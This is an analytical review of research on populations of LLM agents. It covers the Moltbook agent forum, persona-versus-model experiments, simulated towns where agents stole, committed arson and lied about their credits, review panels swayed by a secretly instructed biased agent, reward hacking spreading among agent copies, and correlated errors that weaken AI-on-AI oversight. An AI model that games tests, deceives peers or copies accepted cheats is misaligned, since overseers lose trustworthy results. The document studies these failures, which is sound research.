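To look for norms, they automatically grouped similar posts in the 189 communities with at least 100 posts, then asked a language model whether each group followed a recognizable convention. About 69% of the communities had at least one group that did. But copies of one model would also produce recurring patterns if a community's name and description prompted them in the same way, so this result doesn't show whether the agents learned the conventions or shared them from the start.

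Complaints are better evidence that agents react to what they read. In early February, a token-trading scheme called mbc-20 flooded the forum with machine-readable posts. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed the flood in communities devoted to other things, and 305 of them complained about it. Complaints also appeared in half of the communities that discussed the scheme but had received none of its posts. The agents were clearly responding to events on the forum, but it is less clear whether they learned to object there, because a model that has never seen Moltbook may object to spam just as readily.

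Upvotes may have little effect on what agents write about. In a study of 9,214 agents with a public self-description, Feng and colleagues found that 71% wrote posts less similar to that description after their most upvoted post than before it. The average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. However, agents' posts and comments drift away from their descriptions anyway. Among agents active for at least a week, the cumulative average similarity fell steadily from the first day to the seventh. Without a comparison with some other post in the same agent's history, the drop after the most upvoted post may just be part of that decline. Li and colleagues used shuffled votes as a control and found no effect. They tested a slightly different question, whether agents imitate their own popular posts, but their result is the better reason to doubt that votes influence content much.

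Hostility within a thread is the most convincing case of agents influencing each other directly. When a post contained an attack on another agent, 13.7% of the comments below it were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. The share was 25.9% when the first comment was hostile and 11.1% when it wasn't. Some of this has a common cause, because some subjects provoke everyone who reads them. But language models continue the tone of the text in front of them, so direct influence is likely as well. The effect is local and needn't persist once the agent moves on to another thread.

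Influence can last longer in other networks. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) studied how masculine or feminine the agents' writing was in a large network where agents follow one another. Agents first chose neighbors who wrote like them and later adjusted their own writing toward those neighbors. The final clusters alone would not show how much of the similarity came from each process.

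The two sets of findings conflict less than their summaries suggest. Agents react to their immediate context, sometimes strongly, and new words can spread among them, but Li and colleagues did not find a lasting effect on an agent's later posts.

### Owners, scripts and instructions

Much of the sameness on Moltbook has little to do with models or conversation. *The Moltbook Illusion* cites an early analysis in which about a third of all messages duplicated viral templates. Feng and colleagues found that 30.4% of posts had a title that was used at least three times. The mbc-20 scheme alone accounts for 57.2% of the posts in their data. On February 9 it accounted for 96%, so the similarity of all posts from that day would mostly reflect one trading script.

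*The Moltbook Illusion* identifies four accounts that wrote 32.4% of all comments in its data, nearly all of them on February 5. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds, which suggests that a single operator was working through a list. Yet the four accounts' comments were less alike than ordinary ones, with an average similarity of 0.157 compared with 0.258. One operator who varies the prompts can therefore look like a diverse group of agents.

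To estimate how much people steer the agents, the paper uses the timing of posts. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, but people prompt agents at irregular times. The paper divides the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. Equal gaps score 0, and gaps of one, one and ten hours score a little over 1. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which the paper treats as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which it treats as human-influenced.

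The second label is too strong. An agent can wake on schedule but often not post. If it posts with the same probability p each time it wakes, its score is the square root of 1 − p, or 0.95 for an agent that posts one time in ten. Skipping posts therefore moves a fully automatic agent into the middle range. An outage can raise the score further. The forum went down for 44 hours at the start of February, and if that counts as a gap, an agent with nine four-hour gaps and this one scores 1.5.

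The paper checks its method mainly by looking at which accounts came back first after that outage, but it contradicts itself about the order. It reports that irregular accounts returned first, making up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, yet it explains a later rise in regular accounts by saying that scheduled agents resumed before people did. The 54.8% is best read as the share of accounts with irregular timing, some of which certainly had people behind them.

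The paper also traced six famous themes, including consciousness, Crustafarianism and hostility to humans, to their earliest posts. None of those posts came from an account with clearly regular timing, and the paper concludes that most of the themes had human origins. That is easy to believe of Crustafarianism, given its announcement that "63 Prophet seats remain". Who posted first matters less for consciousness, because a human origin wouldn't explain why the theme appeared in 14,783 posts and comments.

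The phrase "my human" is the clearest example of sameness with a common cause other than a shared model. It appeared in 17.2% of posts before the outage. The skill file includes a suggestion that agents share something they "helped your human with today", so an agent on any model would have seen the phrase before reading any posts. Someone who saw only how common the phrase was could have mistakenly attributed it to a shared model or a fashion among agents.

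### The same persona on another model

An owner can switch an agent to a different model and keep its name, persona file and memory. Comparing the agent's behavior before and after the switch would show which habits come from the model. No study of the forum has systematically tracked such switches, but a simulation comes close to this comparison.

Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, built a small social network and gave its members the identities of real Moltbook agents. Each prompt contained an agent's display name, its self-description and up to five of its past posts. They ran the same identities on different models in different simulations, using five open models of 20 to 32 billion weights from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai. The agents produced 145,090 posts and comments, each with a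 known model and persona.

A classifier that used words and short strings of letters identified the correct model 92% of the time. Its accuracy was 90% on personas that were not in its training data, so it wasn't simply memorizing which persona went with which model. Some obvious clues were that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b kept mentioning audit trails and cryptography, and Z.ai's GLM-4 kept using the phrase "resonated deeply". These habits stayed the same whichever Moltbook identity the model was given.

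The same kind of classifier was less accurate at identifying personas, picking the right one out of 43 in 32.6% of cases. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 92% for models, because guessing would be right 2.3% of the time for personas and 20% for models. An agent that moves to a new model evidently keeps some of its old traits, probably its subjects and interests, while much of its wording changes.

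Roytburg and Ippolito also compared the influence of model and persona directly. They averaged the texts for each combination of model and persona, then found its closest neighbor among the other combinations. In 92% of cases, the closest neighbor had the same model and a different persona. Chance somewhat favored this result, since each combination had about 42 possible neighbors with the same model and only four with the same persona. But most possible neighbors shared neither, so a random choice would have matched the model only about a fifth of the time.

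Changing an agent's model also changed how other agents responded to it. The same persona received an average of 11.5 comments per post when it ran on gpt-oss-20b but 8.9 when it ran on Mistral's Magistral Small, with every other agent in the simulation unchanged.

This is the best evidence so far that the model strongly shapes forum posts even when agents have realistic identities. It also helps to interpret Feng and colleagues' finding that, on the real forum, only 5.8% of agents' posts resembled their author's self-description more closely than a threshold that 5% of random pairings exceed. That result may understate the influence of personas, because a public description is short and may differ from the private persona file, and posts written for a token scheme won't match anyone's interests. In the simulation, where the prompt contained the persona and there was no token scheme, posts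 did reflect the persona.

The simulated agents ran on much smaller models than the commercial ones that many Moltbook agents are thought to use, and stronger models may follow a persona more closely. The simulated agents also read each other's posts, so their texts mix the model's own tendencies with whatever they picked up from one another. If several agents on one model repeat each other's favorite phrases, the model's signature will look stronger than it would if the agents wrote in isolation.

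### What model labels would make possible

Moltbook agents have no model labels because the forum can't access an agent's settings, which are stored on the machine where its owner runs it (*Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, 2026). One agent may also use several models, so even a truthful label could be incomplete.

Without labels showing which model each agent uses, nobody can test even whether two Claude agents on the forum are more alike than a Claude agent and a Gemini agent. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* had labels for only some agents and could only use them to check whether one family of models was responsible for the unusually unstable word use on Moltbook from week to week. Word use was about as unstable among agents labeled as Claude as among unlabeled agents. The paper rightly uses this result to rule out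 one explanation, not to measure how much the model matters.

About 77% of the agents that the paper could match to a model family mentioned Claude. If 77% of all agents on the forum ran on Claude, which is doubtful, two random agents would both run on it about 60% of the time (0.77 × 0.77). Researchers could then easily mistake a habit of Claude's for a norm that the agents had developed together.

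Labels would still not be enough, because owners don't choose models at random. People who want a coding assistant may pick one model and people who want a companion another, and the two groups will write different persona files. A fair test has to change one thing at a time. It would start with forum agents whose owners disclose the model, persona file and other instructions, then run copies of them under several conditions.

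| Condition | What changes |
|---|---|
| Live agents on the forum | Nothing |
| Isolated copies | No posts from other agents |
| Isolated copies on another model | The model as well |
| Isolated copies without the skill file | The platform's instructions as well |

The isolated copies would need something to read, or they would differ from the live agents because they had less to write about. A fixed set of news stories would be enough if the live agents could see the same stories. The copies would also have to run for as many cycles as the live agents and keep their own notes, since some themes appear only after a long run.

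Suppose, for example, that 40% of the live agents write about a theme and 30% of their isolated copies do too. Contact with other agents and people then accounts for about ten percentage points. If only 10% of the isolated copies write about the theme when they run on another model, the original model accounts for 20 of the remaining 30 points. If removing the skill file from the original copies makes no difference, the platform's instructions are not the reason they write about it.

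This subtraction assumes that the influences are additive, which they may not be. GPT-4o rarely started the spiral theme alone but readily continued it once another chatbot had introduced it, and a test using only isolated copies would have missed this. The experiment therefore needs another condition, in which copies running on the other model read the live forum. If they take up the theme less often than the original agents after reading the same posts, the model affects how readily agents take up a theme as well as how often they start one. Roytburg and Ippolito's simulator already controls the models, personas and feed, so it could run a version of this experiment with the feed switched off for some agents.

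## Do populations on one model behave differently from mixed ones?

Researchers can test how a model affects a population by running the same small society of agents several times and changing only the model. A further run with a mix of models can show whether an agent behaves differently when its neighbors use other models.

### Five towns of ten agents

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated town of ten agents for 15 days. The agents could visit more than 40 places, read live news, keep diaries and use over 120 tools. Each had a role, such as conflict mediator or resource strategist. Agents constantly lost energy, had to spend credits to recharge, and died if their energy reached zero. They could also propose laws, which needed the support of 70% of the town. The prompt and tool descriptions described punching, theft and arson as criminal, but agents could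 do all three. The prompt also listed punching as one way to satisfy an agent's need for influence.

Four of the towns ran on one model each. In the fifth, three agents ran on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. The survival data in the table come from the paper, the crime data from Emergence AI's own announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the voting data from Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society*.

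| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Proposals | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 26 | 73% |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 59 | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | 10 | 80% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | 2 | No votes |

(Gizmodo treats the last column as the share of proposals that passed, but Akkil and colleagues define it as the share of individual votes in favor.)

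The crime totals partly reflect how long the agents lived. Gemini's 683 crimes in 15 days come to about 4.6 per agent per day, and Grok's 183 in about four days come to at least that rate. The totals also leave out lies. Angelo (2026) reported in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* that Claude's town was the most stable and had no crime. But when Akkil and colleagues checked suspicious statements against the town's records, they confirmed 18 lies in the Claude town, compared with 12 in the mixed one, five in Gemini's and four in Grok's. Typically, an agent begged its neighbors for credits and falsely said it had none. These counts exaggerate the number of separate lies, because a plea sent to five neighbors counts five times.

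The Claude agents voted almost unanimously, as one might expect from copies of one model. Two votes picked at random in their town match about 96% of the time (0.98² + 0.02²), compared with 53% in the mixed town. However, the share of votes in favor indicates unanimity only when it is close to 0 or 100%. If ten agents all supported the same half of the proposals and all opposed the other half, 50% of their votes would be in favor even though they never disagreed.

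The 98% may also be too high. Each proposal started with its author's vote and passed as soon as six other agents supported it. The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, or 5.7 per proposal, so about three of the ten agents probably didn't vote on a typical proposal. If the agents with doubts took longer to vote, their votes are missing from the figure.

#### Were the runs repeated?

Each run of a town counts as one observation, as does a conversation between two copies, because one agent's action can affect how the others behave. On the first day in the Grok town, an agent named Blackbox punched another, Anchor, who immediately hit back, and within 90 minutes a third agent had started stealing. Each town was run only once, so there is no way to tell whether differences between towns came from the models or from chance.

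Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and report that the numbers varied but each town's general character stayed the same. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain why the Claude town was peaceful and the Grok town collapsed. However, they don't say how many runs there were or how far the results spread, and all the published figures come from one run per town that they considered representative. Chance could easily explain smaller differences, such as whether three or five agents survive in the mixed town.

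The prompts were identical except that each told the agent which model it ran on. The behavior of an agent told it is Grok might partly reflect what has been written about Grok.

The researchers' employer, Emergence AI, also has a commercial interest in the results. It advertises formally verified networks of agents to large businesses in *Building verified autonomy for mission-critical enterprise systems*. The company concludes in its announcement of the experiment that future AI systems need formally verified safety architectures, and Gizmodo pointed out that it sells them.

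### The same models in mixed company

Akkil and colleagues also compared the share of each model's actions that broke a rule in its own town and in the mixed one.

| Model | Town of copies | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

The paper calls the change "normative drift", meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. If each agent in the mixed town had committed violations at the same rate as agents in the town that used only its model, there would have been about 385 violations. The paper counts 237, so mixing seems to have reduced them by more than a third. But the company's announcement gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, and with that figure most of the reduction disappears.

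About two thirds of the reduction comes from the three Grok agents. Calmer neighbors may have restrained them, as Akkil and colleagues suggest, but the roles also differed, because Grok agents filled all ten roles in their own town and only three in the mixed one. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town broke rules in 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6% of their actions, so agents on the same model can differ a lot. A fair comparison would match each agent in the mixed town with the agent that had the same role in its model's own town.

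The paper makes that comparison for one Claude agent, a risk researcher called Kade. Emergence AI concludes from Kade's behavior that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. Kade broke no rules in the Claude town and three in the mixed town, where it threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Flora, a Gemini agent, had burned down Kade's home and the library twice. The other Claude agent in the mixed town broke no rules.

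Three violations in 4,122 actions is a low rate. Kade took 1,826 actions in the Claude town, where the same rate would have produced about 1.3 violations. If violations were independent, there would be about a one in four chance of seeing none. The other nine Claude agents there broke no rules either, so the difference may be real. But nobody in the Claude town burned down Kade's home. A model that keeps the rules unless provoked, and then retaliates, would show the same difference between the towns without learning anything from its neighbors.

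Crime in the mixed town rose steeply and then leveled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed restraint. A simpler explanation is that seven of the ten agents had died, according to the announcement. Two Gemini agents had committed 91% of the violations in the paper's count, so the deaths of one or both could have ended most of the crime.

The towns do show that the same ten roles and rules lead to very different societies on different models. This agrees with Roytburg and Ippolito's finding that a model's habits persist across Moltbook identities. The mixed town adds much weaker evidence about how neighbors affect each other.

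### Panels that revise their scores

To see how agents change one another, it helps to follow them step by step. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, set up small panels that evaluate code, job applicants or research papers. Each agent on a panel has its own persona and gives a score with reasons. It then reads a shared text based on everyone's output and scores the case again, for five rounds in all. The researchers define three trends in the scores:

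- Conformity means that the variance of the agents' scores falls from one round to the next.
- Polarization means that the average score moves closer to the nearest end of the scale.
- Inertia means that the average score changes less than it did between the previous two rounds.

Suppose three reviewers score a paper from 1 to 10.

| Round | Scores | Variance | Average | Distance from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
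| 1 | 5, 7, 9 | 2.67 | 7.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 7, 8, 9 | 0.67 | 8.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 8, 8, 9 | 0.22 | 8.33 | 1.67 |

This panel shows all three trends: the variance shrinks, the average approaches 10, and the increases in the average get smaller, from 1 point to 0.33. In the real panels, the variance fell by about half or more in most set-ups, and the last change in the average was less than about a fifth of the first. Polarization was weaker, at most about half a point, and weakest in hiring.

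These measures track only the interaction, so they don't capture the agents' shared prior. If three copies all give a paper a score of 7 in every round, they show no conformity by this definition, although they agree perfectly. The more alike agents are at the start, the less room they have to converge. A panel of very different models could therefore show more conformity than a panel of near-identical copies.

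The trends aren't necessarily harmful either, since people who exchange good arguments also tend to move closer in their views and then stop changing their minds. Ganesh and colleagues had to look at the decisions themselves to show that convergence does damage.

#### Code, job applicants and papers

For code, one agent wrote programs and four others reviewed them for security, correctness, efficiency and readability. The 280 tasks came from a collection designed to lead models to write insecure code, and a separate program checked the results for known weaknesses. Overall, the share of insecure programs fell by up to half over the rounds. But among programs that the reviewers rated at least 3 out of 5 for readiness, some weaknesses became more common, including one that lets an attacker redirect users to another website.

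Ganesh and colleagues attribute this partly to the writer, which kept introducing the same flaws, and partly to reviewers that grew too confident. Some rise in the scores was justified, because the writer revised the code after every round and it improved on average. Worryingly, the panels missed several of the same weaknesses whichever model they ran on, which suggests the cause was something the models shared before the discussion began.

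In the hiring test, four agents scored applicants for 200 job descriptions. Each résumé had 40 versions that differed only in details hinting at gender and ethnicity, such as hobbies and volunteer work. For two rounds, one agent had secret instructions to favor applicants according to stereotypes. The other agents' scores became biased too, and the bias remained after the researchers removed the instructions. The bias affected the final scores more when it entered early, and more of it remained when it had lasted longer.

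The weights never changed, so the bias must have persisted through the text the agents read. In this test, the software joined the agents' scores and reasons and passed them on. The biased agent also had instructions to write confidently and avoid hedging, which may have made its reasons more persuasive. Restarting with a clean record should remove a bias that arrived this way.

The peer review test used 1,950 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. Three agents reviewed each paper, a fourth summarized the discussion and a fifth replied as the author. Over the rounds, the gap between the average scores of the highest-rated and lowest-rated research areas widened, and different models favored many of the same areas. This is probably the study's clearest sign that discussion strengthens a shared prior. However, papers in some areas may have been better, in which case part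 of the gap would be accurate.

#### New seeds and mixed models

One obvious remedy is to run a panel again with a new random seed, the number that determines which tokens the lottery draws. Ganesh and colleagues ran every set-up ten times with different seeds. Individual scores and programs varied, but the same problems came back. That is what one would expect, because a new seed leads to different draws from the same probabilities. (Changing the probabilities themselves, with a different persona or temperature, is another matter.)

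They also mixed models and conclude that this brought no noticeable benefit. That conclusion is broader than their tests support, because in both tests the reviewers, whose scores make up the panel's judgment, shared a model. For code, they combined a writer on one model with four reviewers on another. In peer review, the author, the summarizer and the reviewers ran on three different models, but all three reviewers ran on the same one.

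Only the hiring test gave every evaluator a different model. The researchers rotated the biased role among the four models, and the bias spread each time. This is good evidence that one model can influence another. It doesn't show that a mixed panel has the same blind spots before discussion, because the bias came from planted instructions, not from the models.

### One accepted cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides a clear case of copies influencing one another. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. The agents got programming problems in which one visible test had a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. They were not allowed to write code just to pass that test, and were supposed to stop and explain why if they couldn't finish honestly.

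Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions from the previous round, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The weights were the same throughout, so someone who tested the model only in isolation would have badly underestimated how often a team of copies cheats.

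#### A common cause in the first round

Some agents in teams also cheated without having seen a teammate cheat. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated, far above the rate for agents working alone.

Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone got that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team members had an empty record and didn't get the sentence, 4 of 68 did. The sentence was a common cause, like the skill file behind "my human" on Moltbook.

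#### Permission or method?

A teammate's accepted cheat suggests that breaking the rule is allowed and shows how to do it. Knowing how matters because the agents had no honest way to pass the test. When Vaid gave solo agents a cheat that worked, with no author or label, the number who cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60.

Agents seem much more likely to copy a cheat when they see that it was accepted. In one experiment, agents saw the same cheat with different labels. When it was marked as accepted, 96% copied it, but when a further line said that an audit had reversed the decision, 68% did. Rejection only partly prevented copying, even when another AI agent reviewed the work. The reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

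The effect faded once agents could no longer see the record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rate was 39%. As on Moltbook, where hostile posts drew hostile replies, agents responded mainly to the text in front of them.

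#### Networks of 256 agents

In larger groups, Vaid let each agent see the unlabeled work of six neighbors and planted one agent that always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

That last comparison is weaker evidence than the planted records, because most agents did not get their cheating neighbors at random. If some networks worked on problems that made cheating more likely, their agents would have had more cheating neighbors and cheated more themselves, even without influence. In a separate experiment, honest teammates' failures also led some agents to cheat. When all six honest teammates had failed the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none of the agents with an empty record. When honest agents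 in the networks posted warnings, the share of cheaters after three rounds was only 12%. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the networks' second problem, so the cheating didn't become a lasting habit there.

### How a shared prior and influence combine

Vaid also showed planted records to other models. The table gives the share of agents that cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the record.

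| Model | No cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold for other versions or tasks. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

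A model therefore has at least two tendencies that matter in a group: how often it starts a behavior and how readily it copies that behavior from others. A model can be low on the first and high on the second. GPT-4.1 seldom started cheating but usually copied it, and GPT-4o did much the same with the spiral theme.

All copies of a model have both tendencies in common, which can make a rare behavior frequent in a team. Suppose that an agent cheats 7% of the time before it has seen a cheat and 94% of the time afterward. In a team of 16 copies, the chance that at least one cheats in the first round is

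1 − 0.93¹⁶ = 0.69.

If everyone sees the first round's work, an average of about 67% of agents will cheat in the second round. The first cheating comes from the prior, and it then spreads through influence. In most teams almost every agent will cheat, and in the rest almost none will.

If half of the team is replaced with agents on a model that never cheats, the chance of a cheat in the first round falls to 44%, and the average share of cheaters in the second round falls to about 23%. If the agents had no contact with each other, the replacement would cut cheating by half. With contact, it cuts cheating by about two thirds, because there are also fewer agents to start it.

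Mixing models can also make things worse for some agents. At the rates in the table, there is about a 31% chance that at least one agent in a team of four gpt-4.1 agents cheats in the first round. If three of the four run on gpt-5.6-luna instead, the chance rises to about 84%, so the remaining gpt-4.1 agent is much more likely to see a cheat and copy it. Whether a mixed population behaves better than a population of copies depends on which models are in it.

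Only parts of this account have experimental support. Vaid tested how often agents cheat with and without a cheat in view, and found that both rates differ between models. But the live teams and networks all ran on gpt-5.6-luna, and the other models saw only planted records, so the figures for mixed teams are predictions. The hiring panels of Ganesh and colleagues confirm that influence can cross between models, but not how the outcome changes with each model's share of the population. Testing that would require many runs of live teams that mix models in several proportions, along with runs of isolated agents on each model.

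The calculation also assumes that every agent is equally likely to see a cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a spread of bad behavior that involved a message board, which agents would probably not have found unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The foundation suggests that these agents may have been easier to influence because the board helped justify what they were already doing. An agent's prior tendency to cheat then affects whether it sees the board, so comparing agents that found the board with those that didn't would overstate how much the board changed their behavior.

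## Do agents on related models make the same mistakes?

Operators often have one agent check another's work, or ask several agents and take the majority answer. Both rely on the agents making different mistakes. The panels of Ganesh and colleagues missed several of the same security weaknesses whichever model they ran on, which gives some reason to doubt that agents' mistakes will differ.

To find out whether models fail together, researchers mainly compare their wrong answers. A test question usually has one right answer, and two models can both give it without having anything else in common. There are more ways to be wrong, so a shared mistake is better evidence of a connection. For example, if two pupils both date the Peace of Westphalia to 1684 instead of 1648, they probably learned the date from the same source.

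Accuracy also raises agreement by itself. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 81% of questions, so they agree at least that often. If each is right only half the time, both are right on 25%.

### The same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. The answers came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University.

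| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer, if models picked among the wrong options at random | 13% | 33% |

(The random rate is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while Helm's have four.)

Nearly all pairs of models matched more often than they would by chance. The oddest pair was Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3. They gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no announced link between them.

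Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each shared feature mattered with the others held constant. On Hugging Face, the mistakes of two models matched 6.6 percentage points more often if they had the same developer, and 7.6 points more often if they had the same architecture. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. Mistakes also matched more often between more accurate models. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate was about 13.5 points higher on Helm and 5 points higher on Hugging Face.

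Even unrelated models can match more often than the random rate, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and any model that gets it wrong picks the first 70% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. Two unrelated models that are both wrong will then pick the same option 53.5% of the time (0.49 + 0.0225 + 0.0225). *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by comparing each pair of models with a separate baseline for each question, which reflects how attractive that question's wrong options are to other models.

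### Correcting for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, take another approach. Their measure, called CAPA, uses right and wrong answers but subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The observed agreement is the agreement rate from the first section, averaged over all the questions. For chance agreement, they imagine two independent models with average accuracies a and b that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. With k options per question, such models agree with probability

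ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1).

If two models agree on 80% of four-option questions and each is right 80% of the time, their chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65, and their similarity is 0.42. If another pair agrees equally often but each model is right only half the time, chance agreement is 0.33 and similarity is 0.70. The less accurate pair must share many more mistakes to agree that often.

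Goel and colleagues used the measure to study models that grade other models. Nine judges marked the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Similarity and marks still correlated at between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers adjusted for the models' real accuracy. One Qwen judge with 72 billion weights marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers right and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%.

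Shared mistakes are enough to produce this result. A judge without an answer key can only compare an answer with its own, so it will tend to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, and underrated more accurate ones.

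In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' findings and complicates plans to have AI systems supervise each other, because people will rely on such supervision most when models are too capable for people to check.

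### Hard questions or similar models?

Neither study fully allows for the difficulty of the questions. If all models succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, their errors will coincide even if each model works independently. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) makes this objection. Garg also co-wrote the Kim study, and Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper that introduced the term "algorithmic monoculture".

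A reanalysis of both leaderboards used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. It treated each answer option as a separate item, so the estimates also capture how tempting each wrong option is. On Helm, most of the excess correlation then disappeared, and some pairs of models were even slightly less alike than the method predicted.

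That could mean that Helm's models share no more mistakes than the difficulty of the questions would cause. But the method infers difficulty from the same models' answers, which can hide a shared error. If every pupil in a class has the textbook with the misprint, they all write 1684, and the method attributes their mistake to an extremely hard question instead of to the textbook. Only the answers of pupils with another textbook would show that the question is easy.

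When Jo and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the models showed almost no excess correlation with one another. Correlation among OpenAI's models appeared as the researchers added other developers' models to the analysis. They also proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty and ability can explain any correlation.

They conclude that the Helm data can't show whether the models form a monoculture. The evidence is clearer in Hugging Face's larger and more varied collection, where the models fell into two clusters. The clusters seemed to match who had built the models and which model family they came from, and did not match the models' accuracy or the subjects they were good at. So at least some of these models' shared error comes from their origins.

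A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the agents share, whatever caused it. A differently trained model might correct a mistake that comes from shared training, but it won't help when the question lacks the information needed to answer it.

### What a correlated vote is worth

A short calculation shows how much correlation takes away from a group. Suppose that n agents each estimate a number, that their errors all have the same variance s², and that every pair of errors has the same correlation r. The variance of their average has two parts. The agents' own variances contribute n terms of s², and the pairs contribute n(n − 1) terms of rs². Averaging divides the total by n²:

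variance of the average = s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent agents has a variance of s²/m. The correlated group is therefore as reliable as m independent agents if

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 100 agents and a correlation of 0.3, m is 100/30.7, so the group counts as about 3.3 independent agents. Ten agents count as 2.7, and adding more can never raise m above 1/0.3, or about 3.33. Once a group has about ten members, lowering the correlation helps far more than adding agents.

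The formula assumes equal correlations, which can be far from true in a mixed population. If 99 identical agents and one independent agent each get one vote, their average correlation is 0.98 and the formula gives 1.02, although the group contains two independent opinions. An operator who gave each model equal weight would get the benefit of both.

For majority votes, the formula is only a rough guide. If 100 agents are each right 70% of the time, and they all give the same answer on 30% of yes-or-no questions but answer independently on the rest, their errors have a correlation of 0.3. The majority is right about 91% of the time (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 1), much better than the 78% for three independent agents. But a million agents would do no better than 91%, because they would still all give the same wrong answer on 9% of questions.

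#### Measured correlations

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

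People did better on this measure, with simulated groups of ten drawn from the human labels counting as four to six independent judges across three sets of questions. But the comparison favors people, because the majority of human labels determined the correct answers. If all the models read the word "contradiction" more broadly than people do, every such case counts as a shared error, and wrong answers of "contradiction" made up about half of the errors on the questions that all nine models missed.

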